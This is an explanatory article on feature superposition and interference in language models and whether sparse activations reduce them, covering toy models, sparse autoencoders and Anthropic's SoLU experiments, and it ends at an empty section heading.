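# Sparse activations as a remedy for feature interference in language models

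## What features, interference and sparsity mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that encodes properties of the text, such as whether the language is French or whether a quotation is still open. Models seem to represent many more properties than the lists have entries, so properties share entries, and the presence of one distorts the reading of another. Researchers call the sharing superposition and the distortion interference. One proposed remedy is sparse activation, which lets only a few units of the network be non-zero on any given input without removing the connections between them.

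The problem matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers could work out a computation directly from the units if each unit carried one property. When units carry mixtures, researchers first have to separate the properties, and they have no known correct answer to check the result against.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

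Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer's step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

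h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h′)

Here h′ is the stream after attention has added its part. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the *d* numbers into a much longer list, one number per neuron. The function σ then acts on each number separately. In the simplest case σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The matrix W₂ brings the long list back to *d* numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Each neuron's activation therefore depends on how well the stream matches its row of W₁, and the neuron adds its column of W₂ to the stream in proportion to that activation. Apart from the constant b₂, the layer's output is a weighted sum of these columns, with one term for each neuron whose activation isn't zero.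 The sparser the activations, the fewer terms the sum has.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. This definition is loose, and attempts to tighten it have not gone very well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of the vocabulary used here. The first, any function of the input, allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, properties that humans understand, excludes any that a model has learned but people have not discovered. They tentatively settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

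Most work then assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If wᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and fᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Feature *i* can be read by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A neuron in the next layer does this with its row of W₁, so a later layer can pick up a linearly represented feature in a single step. There is decent support for the assumption that features are represented linearly. Simple linear classifiers find many properties in activations, and adding a direction to the activations often steers the output as expected. There are also counterexamples, such as quantities that models represent along curves rather than straight lines, and Barez and colleagues treat the linear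 picture as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Feature directions may or may not line up with individual neurons. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would change the coordinates but not what the model computes. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a single MLP neuron means than what a single coordinate of the residual stream means.

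### Polysemantic neurons, and superposition as one explanation

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are the norm in language models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. A neuron could fail that test because its pattern is hard to put into words, so the figure alone does not show how many are polysemantic. But the essay also cites Geva and colleagues, who identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

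Superposition would explain this. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A network can thus represent more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate small overlaps, which Elhage and colleagues argue it can when each feature is rare. Once features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without that requirement, a network that had simply garbled its inputs would count as showing superposition.

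Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition a hypothesis about its cause, one that Barez and colleagues still describe as unproven for large language models. The implication runs only one way. More features than neurons guarantees polysemantic neurons, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, even in a layer that has more neurons than features:

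- **Rotation.** Put two features on two neurons, one each, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original, so nothing is lost and nothing overlaps. This is the example that Shi and colleagues use to separate the two ideas.
- **Accidents of training.** Random starting weights can set several features off towards the same neuron, and regularisation or noise can keep them there even in a layer with ample width. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives a related reason: there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping groups of neurons than with one neuron per feature, so training is more likely to land on an overlapping one.
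- **Correlated features.** If two properties usually occur together, one neuron may carry a weighted mixture of both.
- **The task itself.** The product xy equals ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, so a network that multiplies may well have neurons for x+y and x−y. Someone who expected neurons for x and y would call them polysemantic.
- **Other formats.** A network might represent some features non-linearly, or memorise answers through a dense code that has no features in any useful sense. The essay regards the known constructions of the latter kind as too contrived for ordinary training to produce.

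The essay's author suspects that superposition nonetheless causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models. The practical worry is that a method may make neurons more monosemantic by fixing only the easier cases. For example, a training constraint that merely rotates features onto the neuron axes would make every neuron monosemantic without changing the ratio of features to dimensions.

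### Overlap and interference

The overlap of two features is the inner product of their directions. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Interference is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own, so it varies with the input.

Take two directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Their overlap is the cosine of 60 degrees, 0.5. Reading feature 1 along its own direction gives f₁ + 0.5f₂, and reading feature 2 gives f₂ + 0.5f₁. If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), there are four cases:

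| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The overlap is 0.5 in every row, but the reading of feature 1 is wrong only in the two rows where feature 2 is on. If feature 2 occurs in one token out of a thousand, the reading of feature 1 is wrong on one token out of a thousand. Making feature 2 rarer would reduce the errors without changing the angle.

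When there are many features, Shi and colleagues split the reading of one feature into a signal and a sum of cross-talk terms. Each term is the overlap between that feature's direction and another's, multiplied by the other feature's current strength. A term is zero if either factor is zero, so interference can be reduced by pulling directions apart or by having fewer interfering features active at once. Sparse activation mostly aims for the second, and it helps only to the extent that the few active units correspond to features.

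Interference also depends on how the activations are read. In the example, reading feature 1 along (1, −0.58) instead of along w₁ cancels feature 2 exactly. This works because there are two features in two dimensions. When *n* features of unit length share *d* dimensions and *n* is larger than *d*, no set of linear readings can be exact for all of them on every input, and the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least n(n−d)/d. For three features in a plane, this minimum is 1.5. Three directions at 120 degrees reach it, with each of the six ordered pairs contributing 0.25. Superposition therefore makes some overlap unavoidable, but it does not by itself determine the amount of interference.

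A non-linear reading can do better than a linear one. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading in the table and replacing negative results with zero removes the false readings in the second and third rows, but it also lowers the reading for a feature active alone at full strength from 1 to 0.5. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learn similar trade-offs.

### Four things called sparsity

"Sparse" means mostly zero, and the literature applies the word to four different objects.

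Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature occurs in the data. It is a property of the data, so the model's designer does not choose it. For example, most texts do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and most tokens are not the closing bracket of a Python function.

Activation sparsity means that only a few of a model's neurons are non-zero on a given input, and which ones depends on the input. A designer can impose it, for instance by zeroing all but the strongest neurons in each MLP layer, as Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) do in *Sparse Transformer*.

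A sparse code is a second description of activations that may themselves be dense. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, wide network that converts a model's activation vector into a long code with few non-zero entries, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. As with sparse neurons, which code units are active depends on the input. But researchers usually train the SAE on a finished model and leave the model's computation unchanged, so the SAE may describe interference more clearly without removing any of it. An SAE used this way is post-hoc under the distinction that Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Post-hoc methods explain a fixed model through an approximation of it, while intrinsic methods place the interpretable parts on the path that produces the output.

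Weight sparsity means that most of a model's weights are zero, and the same ones are zero for every input. A model with sparse weights can still have most of its neurons active at once, and one with sparse activations can have only nonzero weights.

Three pieces of notation recur with all of these. Take the four activations (2, −3, 0.5, 0).

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a vector, here 3. It measures how sparse the vector is, but it is awkward to train against because small changes to the entries don't change the count, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

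The L1 penalty is the common substitute. It adds a constant times the sum of the entries' absolute values to the training loss. Here that sum is 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5. The penalty pushes large and small entries towards zero equally strongly. If the rest of the loss is half the squared distance from the original four numbers and the constant is 0.5, the total loss is lowest at (1.5, −2.5, 0, 0). L0 has fallen from 3 to 2, as intended, but the two remaining nonzero entries have also shrunk. Shi and colleagues list this shrinkage, which makes the strengths too low even where the directions are right, among the known faults of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

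Instead of using a penalty, TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the example becomes (2, 0, 0.5, 0). The variant AbsTopK ranks entries by magnitude and gives (2, −3, 0, 0). The remaining entries keep their full size, but the designer has to choose K, and plain TopK keeps the same number of entries for every input, however many features the input contains.

### How researchers score interpretability

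The oldest method is to collect the texts on which a unit fires most strongly and judge whether they have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues did this for 20 randomly sampled neurons, using examples at several levels of activation instead of only the highest. The method is slow, and researchers may see patterns because they hope to find them.

Auto-interpretability uses language models to describe units and to test the descriptions. One model sees texts on which the unit fires and writes a description. A scoring model then receives the description, without the activations, and predicts where the unit fires on new texts. The accuracy of these predictions can be scored in several ways. In simulation, the model estimates the unit's activation token by token, and the score is the correlation with the real values; *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses this method. In detection, the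 model predicts only whether the unit fires somewhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that detection and fuzzing scores can differ in an informative way. If a unit fires on "bank" only in financial texts, the description "the word bank" will do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, because it names the token but omits the context.

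These scores are hard to compare across papers because the protocols differ. Korznikov and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini 20 held-out passages per neuron, ten where the neuron is silent and ten where it fires, sampled in proportion to activation strength. They report the share classified correctly, averaged over 100 neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a detection score that uses the ten strongest passages and ten random ones, and measures how well the scoring model ranks the strongest above the random ones. Chance is 0.5 in both, but a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly and a mix of meanings when it fires weakly should score higher under the second procedure.

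Circuit size is the number of units needed to reproduce a behaviour. For one prompt, a researcher ranks neurons by their effect on the model's prediction and adds them to a set, called the circuit, until the set alone reproduces the behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues test for this with two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability of the predicted token when everything outside the circuit is set to zero, divided by its probability in the intact model, and should be near 1. Completeness is the token's probability when the circuit itself is set to zero, divided by the same intact-model probability, and should be near 0. At the same faithfulness, a circuit with fewer neurons gives a more readable explanation.

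None of these scores measures interference. A direct measurement needs the true strength of every feature on every input, plus the direction along which the model reads it. An experimenter has both for a toy network, having invented its features, but nobody has them for a trained language model. Neurons can also have poor descriptions without any interference, as with the two features rotated by 45 degrees, and a unit can have an excellent description while the vector it adds to the residual stream overlaps with hundreds of others. Shi and colleagues note that a high auto-interpretability score does not even establish that the description names a unit the model uses. Circuit size can miss a neuron's second, unrelated meaning, because that meaning does no harm on a prompt where it never comes up.

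A sparse design can earn a better score because interference fell, moved, or only became harder to detect. If it fell, the model reads the same features with less error. It may instead have moved from the neurons to the residual stream. A layer with thousands of neurons writes into a stream of perhaps a few hundred dimensions, so the vectors it writes must overlap there even if each neuron represents a single feature. If interference only became harder to detect, it may persist in weak activations or in units that the score doesn't sample.

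## Small networks with known features

Sparse activations should reduce interference because, when fewer features are active at once, fewer cross-talk terms distort the reading of each one. Toy networks are good for testing this because the experimenters know the true features.

### Silencing neurons instead of removing connections

Suppose some neurons in a layer are useful for French text and others for Python code. A weight mask is the same for every input, so it can remove a connection only if the model can do without it on all inputs. Activation sparsity lets the set of active neurons change with the input. The French neurons can be zero on a line of code, so any overlap between their output directions and those of the Python neurons does no harm there. They can still fire on French text with all their connections in place.

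A weight mask also can't remove the overlap while the model still represents *n* features in *d* dimensions, because the total squared overlap of any *n* unit-length directions is at least n(n−d)/d, even if most of their entries are zero. The mask may shift the overlap onto pairs of features that rarely occur together. Activation sparsity doesn't change the overlaps but reduces the number of terms in the interference sum. Weight sparsity may still make neurons easier to trace by giving them fewer connections, and experiments on language models with sparse weights test that separately.

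### The error from K active features

The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Suppose K features are active, each at strength 1, and all feature directions are random unit vectors in *d* dimensions. Take a feature *i* that is absent, so that its correct reading is 0. Its actual reading is

error = wᵢ·w₁ + wᵢ·w₂ + … + wᵢ·w_K

If we choose the axes so that wᵢ lies along the first one, each inner product is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the *d* coordinates sum to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so the average square of each is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so each term has mean zero and variance 1/d. The K terms are independent, so their variances add up to K/d, and the standard deviation of the error is √(K/d).

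The table shows the results for d = 1024. The last column is the number of absent features, out of 10,000, that would have a reading above 0.5, halfway between absent and present, if the error is roughly normal.

| Active features K | Standard deviation of the error | Absent features read above 0.5, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | fewer than 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.25 | about 230 |
| 256 | 0.5 | about 1,590 |

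With eight active features a simple threshold almost never goes wrong. With 256, the false readings far outnumber the features that are really there.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that all active features have equal strength, and this assumption matters a lot in practice. If strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces K. Eight features at strength 1 plus 248 at strength 0.05 give a standard deviation of 0.092, compared with 0.088 for the eight alone. Zeroing the 248 weak features would cut L0 from 256 to 8 but barely change the interference. A large drop in the number of active units is therefore weak evidence of a large drop in interference, unless the silenced units were firing strongly.

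The error of √(K/d) is also only typical, and the worst case is larger. Overlaps between random directions are usually around 1/√d in size, but if K of them happen to have the same sign, the error is closer to K/√d. Keeping that small requires *d* to grow with K². Shi and colleagues similarly report that a single linear reading needs a width nearly quadratic in K to work for every combination of K active features, while decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the vector can work with a width roughly linear in K, so having fewer active features helps in both cases.

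Finally, the calculation takes the directions as given. A network learns its directions during training, and which ones it learns depends on how often features occur together.

### Rarer features lead to more superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied this dependence in a network that compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it. The input *x* has *n* entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input to m numbers, with m smaller than *n*, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

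x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *i* of W is the direction of feature *i*, so the matrix WᵀW lists every overlap in the network. The bias b has one entry per feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters assign to each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and only two dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The second and third columns below are calculated from the set-up, and the last column shows what they found.

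| Feature sparsity S | Average number of active features | Inputs with two or more active | Learned arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 100% | The two most important features at right angles, the other three not represented |
| 80% | 1 | 26% | The four most important in two pairs of opposite directions, the fifth not represented |
| 90% | 0.5 | 8% | All five, as a pentagon |

A network without the ReLU never represents more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, rarer features lead to more superposition. Larger networks (20 features in 5 dimensions, 80 in 20) behaved in much the same way.

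In the smallest case, Shi and colleagues put two on-or-off features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, so that the stored number is f₁ − f₂. Taking the positive part as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2 gives the right answer unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as absent. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing feature 1 perfectly and always reading feature 2 as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the line is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without.

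Elhage and colleagues explain the general case by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. As features get rarer, most inputs have either no active feature or just one. With one active feature, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU turns the resulting negative reading into zero. A negative bias can also cancel the error from a small positive overlap, although it weakens correct readings too. Packing in more features then increases the loss only on inputs with several active features, which become increasingly rare.

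The toy network complicates the case for sparse activations. √(K/d) falls when K falls, provided that the overlaps stay the same. But in the toy network, overlap increases when fewer features are active at a time, because it then adds less to the loss. The experiment varied feature sparsity, not activation sparsity, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a designer forces most neurons to zero. But the same reasoning plausibly applies. If few neurons write to the residual stream at once, overlap between their output directions adds less to the loss, so training pushes those directions apart less strongly. The calculation for random directions could then overstate the benefit of sparse activations.

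### The pentagon by hand

The pentagon is small enough to work out in full, using idealised weights rather than the ones that the trained network learned. Five unit vectors are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different features sum to 7.5, the minimum for five unit vectors in two dimensions. A bias of −0.309 on every feature is just enough to cancel the false reading that one feature causes in its neighbours.

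| Active, at strength 1 | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through correctly, though weakened from 1 to 0.691. A feature weaker than 0.309 would disappear. Two neighbours come through perfectly, because the boost that each gives the other cancels the bias. Two features that are not neighbours erase each other, and the output contains only the feature between them, which was absent from the input.

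A better decoder could not fix the last case, because the vectors for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the vector for feature 2. The compressed input is therefore identical to one in which feature 2 is active alone at strength 0.618. Imposing sparsity at this point by keeping only the largest of the five readings would select feature 2 by a wide margin, making the mistake look cleaner without correcting it. Five of the ten possible pairs are non-neighbours, so at 90 per cent sparsity about 3.6 per cent of inputs have one such pair active and no other features. The match with a single feature is less exact when the two strengths differ.

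The shrinkage, at least, comes from the positive overlaps. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions at 120 degrees to each other, where every overlap is −0.5. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings of the other two without any bias, so the active feature is read exactly at any strength. But if all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and the input looks the same as one with no active features.

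### Simultaneous and alternating interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls these failures alternating and simultaneous interference. If two features, A and B, have overlapping directions, alternating interference occurs when A is present and B is absent. A then causes a reading for B, which the network has to discount. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present. Each distorts the reading of the other, and the network has to distinguish two features at normal strength from, say, one at double strength.

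Alternating interference is usually the easier kind to filter. In the earlier example of two directions at 60 degrees, a single ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removed the false readings. But its output is 0.5 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, although A is equally strong in both cases. Making the two outputs equal takes a function that rises and then goes flat, such as ReLU(2r − 1) − ReLU(2r − 2), where r is the reading before the threshold. This uses two neurons for one feature and works only because the strengths are fixed. If they vary, a weak A on its own can give the same reading as a strong B on its own.

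Simultaneous interference also falls faster than alternating interference as features become rarer. If each of two features is present with probability p, independently of the other, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1−p) and both with probability p². Going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.01 therefore cuts alternating interference from 18 per cent of inputs to about 2 per cent, and simultaneous interference from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so it shrinks at about the same rate as alternating interference. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that the harm from simultaneous interference largely determines whether a network uses superposition.

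Making fewer features active at once works similarly. Going from 256 active features to 8 reduces the number of active pairs from 32,640 to 28, and a single active feature causes no simultaneous interference. Alternating interference remains, because even one active feature causes a false reading in every feature that its direction overlaps with. For random directions in 1,024 dimensions, these readings are small, around 0.03. In the pentagon they are 0.309, and the network still needs its bias, which weakens the correct readings too. In the third row of the table, features 1 and 3 each cause an error of 0.309 in feature 2, and the sum is more than a bias designed for one such error can remove.

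Some features can never be present together, so superposing them causes especially little interference. For example, a token cannot complete both "social security" and "prime factors". In Pythia 1B, a small open language model, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found three neurons in one early layer that all fire on "social security" but otherwise fire on largely different, unrelated phrases. Some of those phrases activate an individual neuron more strongly than "social security" does. The sum of the three activations still separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other token combinations the researchers observed. All three neurons are polysemantic, but a later layer could recover the feature from their sum with little error.

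### Monosemantic neurons at the same loss

The toy network discussed so far has no hidden layer of neurons between the compressed vector and the output. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, added one and asked whether training could make its neurons monosemantic. They used 512 features, each present on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these to 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover the original 512 features.

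In this set-up the experimenters fix the overlaps in the input, so training can't change them. By the earlier formula, eight features with unit-length directions and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 would cause an error of about 0.2 in the reading of any other feature. A typical active feature has a strength of 0.5, so the network has substantial interference to filter.

To score a neuron, the experimenters activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted it as monosemantic if the ratio was above 0.999. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. At low rates, most neurons were polysemantic.

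The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started training with all biases near −1. A negative bias encourages sparse activations because the neuron fires only when its input matches its weights closely enough. At first no neurons fired, so the network could not learn. The researchers therefore let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched off the decay for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on the activations gave similar monosemanticity, but too strong a penalty worsened performance on the task, and too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons.

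This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that interference fell. The loss in this task is the squared error in recovering the features, so two networks with the same loss recover them equally well overall. The networks differed in how they divided the features among their neurons, but the output errors were about as large as before.

Some polysemantic neurons also remained. With 64 input dimensions, there were 65 neurons with positive biases, most of which responded to most features. There were 33 neurons with positive biases with 32 dimensions, and 130 with 128. Together, these neurons compute an approximately linear function of the input, which adjusts how confident the network's output is. They help read nearly every feature, but they make up 6 per cent of the layer, so they would hardly affect a score averaged over all neurons.

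The remaining experiments show what the result depends on:

- **Width.** More neurons gave more monosemantic neurons. In layers with 256 to 512 neurons, the negative starting bias made the loss slightly worse, and above 512, when neurons outnumbered features, it made the loss slightly better. Superposition in language models supposedly arises because they have too few neurons for their features, so the favourable case may not be the relevant one.
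- **Feature frequency.** Monosemantic neurons became less common once more than about 16 features were active per input, a quarter of the input dimension. They had nearly disappeared by 128, twice the input dimension.
- **The task.** When the network had to compute absolute values of differences between features, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but a negative starting bias was no longer enough to produce them reliably. It also took a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.
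- **Sparse connections.** Wide layers are expensive, so the experimenters tried removing connections at random and keeping the same ones throughout training. Even modest amounts of this raised the loss considerably, and dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. That fits the argument against fixed masks, but a random mask is about the least favourable version of weight sparsity, and a learned one could do much better.

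### Less superposition by dropping features

A network can also reduce superposition by representing fewer features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause the largest possible error, reduces superposition in toy networks. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked for the reason using networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at sparsity levels from 78 to 90 per cent. At every sparsity level, adversarial training left more features with directions of almost zero length, meaning that the network did not represent them.

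Elimadi then made 30 of the features strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary network dropped no features at 88 and 90 per cent sparsity.

The experiment's settings nearly guarantee this striking match. An attacker could alter an input by up to 10 per cent of the average input length, most of which comes from the strong features. By rough arithmetic, that limit is about 0.9 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwhelm it. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones kept, but the printed formula for interference compares the network's dimensions, not its features. This may be a notation error, but it makes the counts of dropped features safer evidence than the interference result.

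Superposition here means features per dimension, and that ratio fell because the network represented fewer features, not because it separated the same ones better. Forcing most neurons to zero could lower the ratio in the same way if the network stops representing rare or weak features, so researchers who see a lower ratio need to check which features the network still represents.

### Computing with overlapping features

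Most of the networks above only store features and read them back. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, and its MLP layers may do so with fewer neurons than features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls this computational superposition and distinguishes it from representational superposition, which occurs in a compressed vector such as the residual stream. Interference is harder to analyse in computational superposition because of the non-linear step.

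*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies the task of computing, for every pair of m on-or-off features, whether both are on. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Each neuron is monosemantic, but 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. The alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are on.

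If both features are on, all of those neurons fire. If features 1 and 7 are on instead, only the few neurons whose subsets also contain 7 fire, and the average stays close to zero. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, although the number of answers grows as m². This holds even if the inputs already overlap.

The design depends on few features being on at once, because the bound on the error when one member of the pair is on grows with the square of the number of active features. So sparsity again favours overlap. The rarer the features, the better a layer of entirely polysemantic neurons can replace a much larger monosemantic one. Hänni and colleagues also show that such layers can be stacked if extra layers correct the errors before they build up, and that the answers can already be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. The proofs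 cover on-or-off features and very large networks, and they don't show how much of this happens in a trained language model.

These savings are limited. The number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width, but Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks including the one with pairs, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Doubling the neurons therefore raises this limit slightly less than fourfold. The limit applies even when at most two input features are on at once, so making features even rarer does not raise it.

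The proof counts the bits needed to specify the network's parameters. A network that can compute any one of many different sets of features needs enough parameters to specify which set it computes. Adler and Shavit conclude that sparsifying a model's weights beyond some limit removes some of what it can compute. Silencing neurons on a given input removes no parameters, so this limit is not an argument against sparse activations. Sparse weights can also meet the bound if the network is wide enough to keep the same number of nonzero weights.

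## SoLU and the limits of training neurons to be sparse

In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a negative starting bias was enough to make most neurons monosemantic at about the same loss. The AI company Anthropic had already tried for a similar effect in language models of realistic size. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layer with one that makes the layer's neurons compete. More of the neurons then looked interpretable in a blinded test, and the models performed about as well as before. But the step that restored their performance also seems to have reintroduced superposition.

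### How SoLU suppresses weak activations

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1, so each neuron keeps some share of its input, and the share depends on that input alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the share depend on the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax raises e to the power of each entry of x and divides each result by their sum. The resulting values add up to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the values for all the others.

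If four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 114.6. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives each strong neuron a share of 0.476 and each weak one a share of 0.024. Multiplying the inputs by these shares gives about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), which Elhage and colleagues round to (2, 0, 2, 0). The strong neurons go from four times as active as the weak ones to 80 times as active. With inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is a quarter and the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

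SoLU might discourage superposition because it shrinks a feature more when the feature is spread across several neurons. If a feature represented by a vector of length 4 has its own neuron, the input is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95 per cent of the length. If the feature uses four neurons equally, the input is (2, 2, 2, 2) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1 and so keeps only 25 per cent. A network that needs a feature to have a strong effect therefore does better to give it its own neuron.

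Whether an input counts as large depends on the width of the layer. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a neuron needs an input of about 8.3 to keep half of it when all the other inputs are zero, because each zero adds 1 to the softmax denominator.

SoLU doesn't make activations strictly sparse, because a softmax share is never exactly zero. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) has an L0 of 4 both before and after SoLU. Korznikov and colleagues object that a neuron's other meanings can therefore persist in small activations. Shrinking weak activations also does little to reduce interference. By the earlier calculation for random directions, completely removing the two weak neurons from (4, 1, 4, 1) would lower the typical error by only about 3 per cent.

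### The performance cost and the extra LayerNorm

Language models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is −ln(p) nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats.

Models with SoLU and no other changes performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. One would expect such a loss if ordinary models benefit from superposition.

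Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, the penalty disappeared. They trained models with one to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases the losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3.

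Results on seven standard tests were also similar overall. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic, and the ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The TriviaQA result could reflect a loss of rare features, but one test out of seven is weak evidence for that. Training the SoLU models took less than 1 per cent longer. The researchers had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may understate its performance.

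### What the blinded study found

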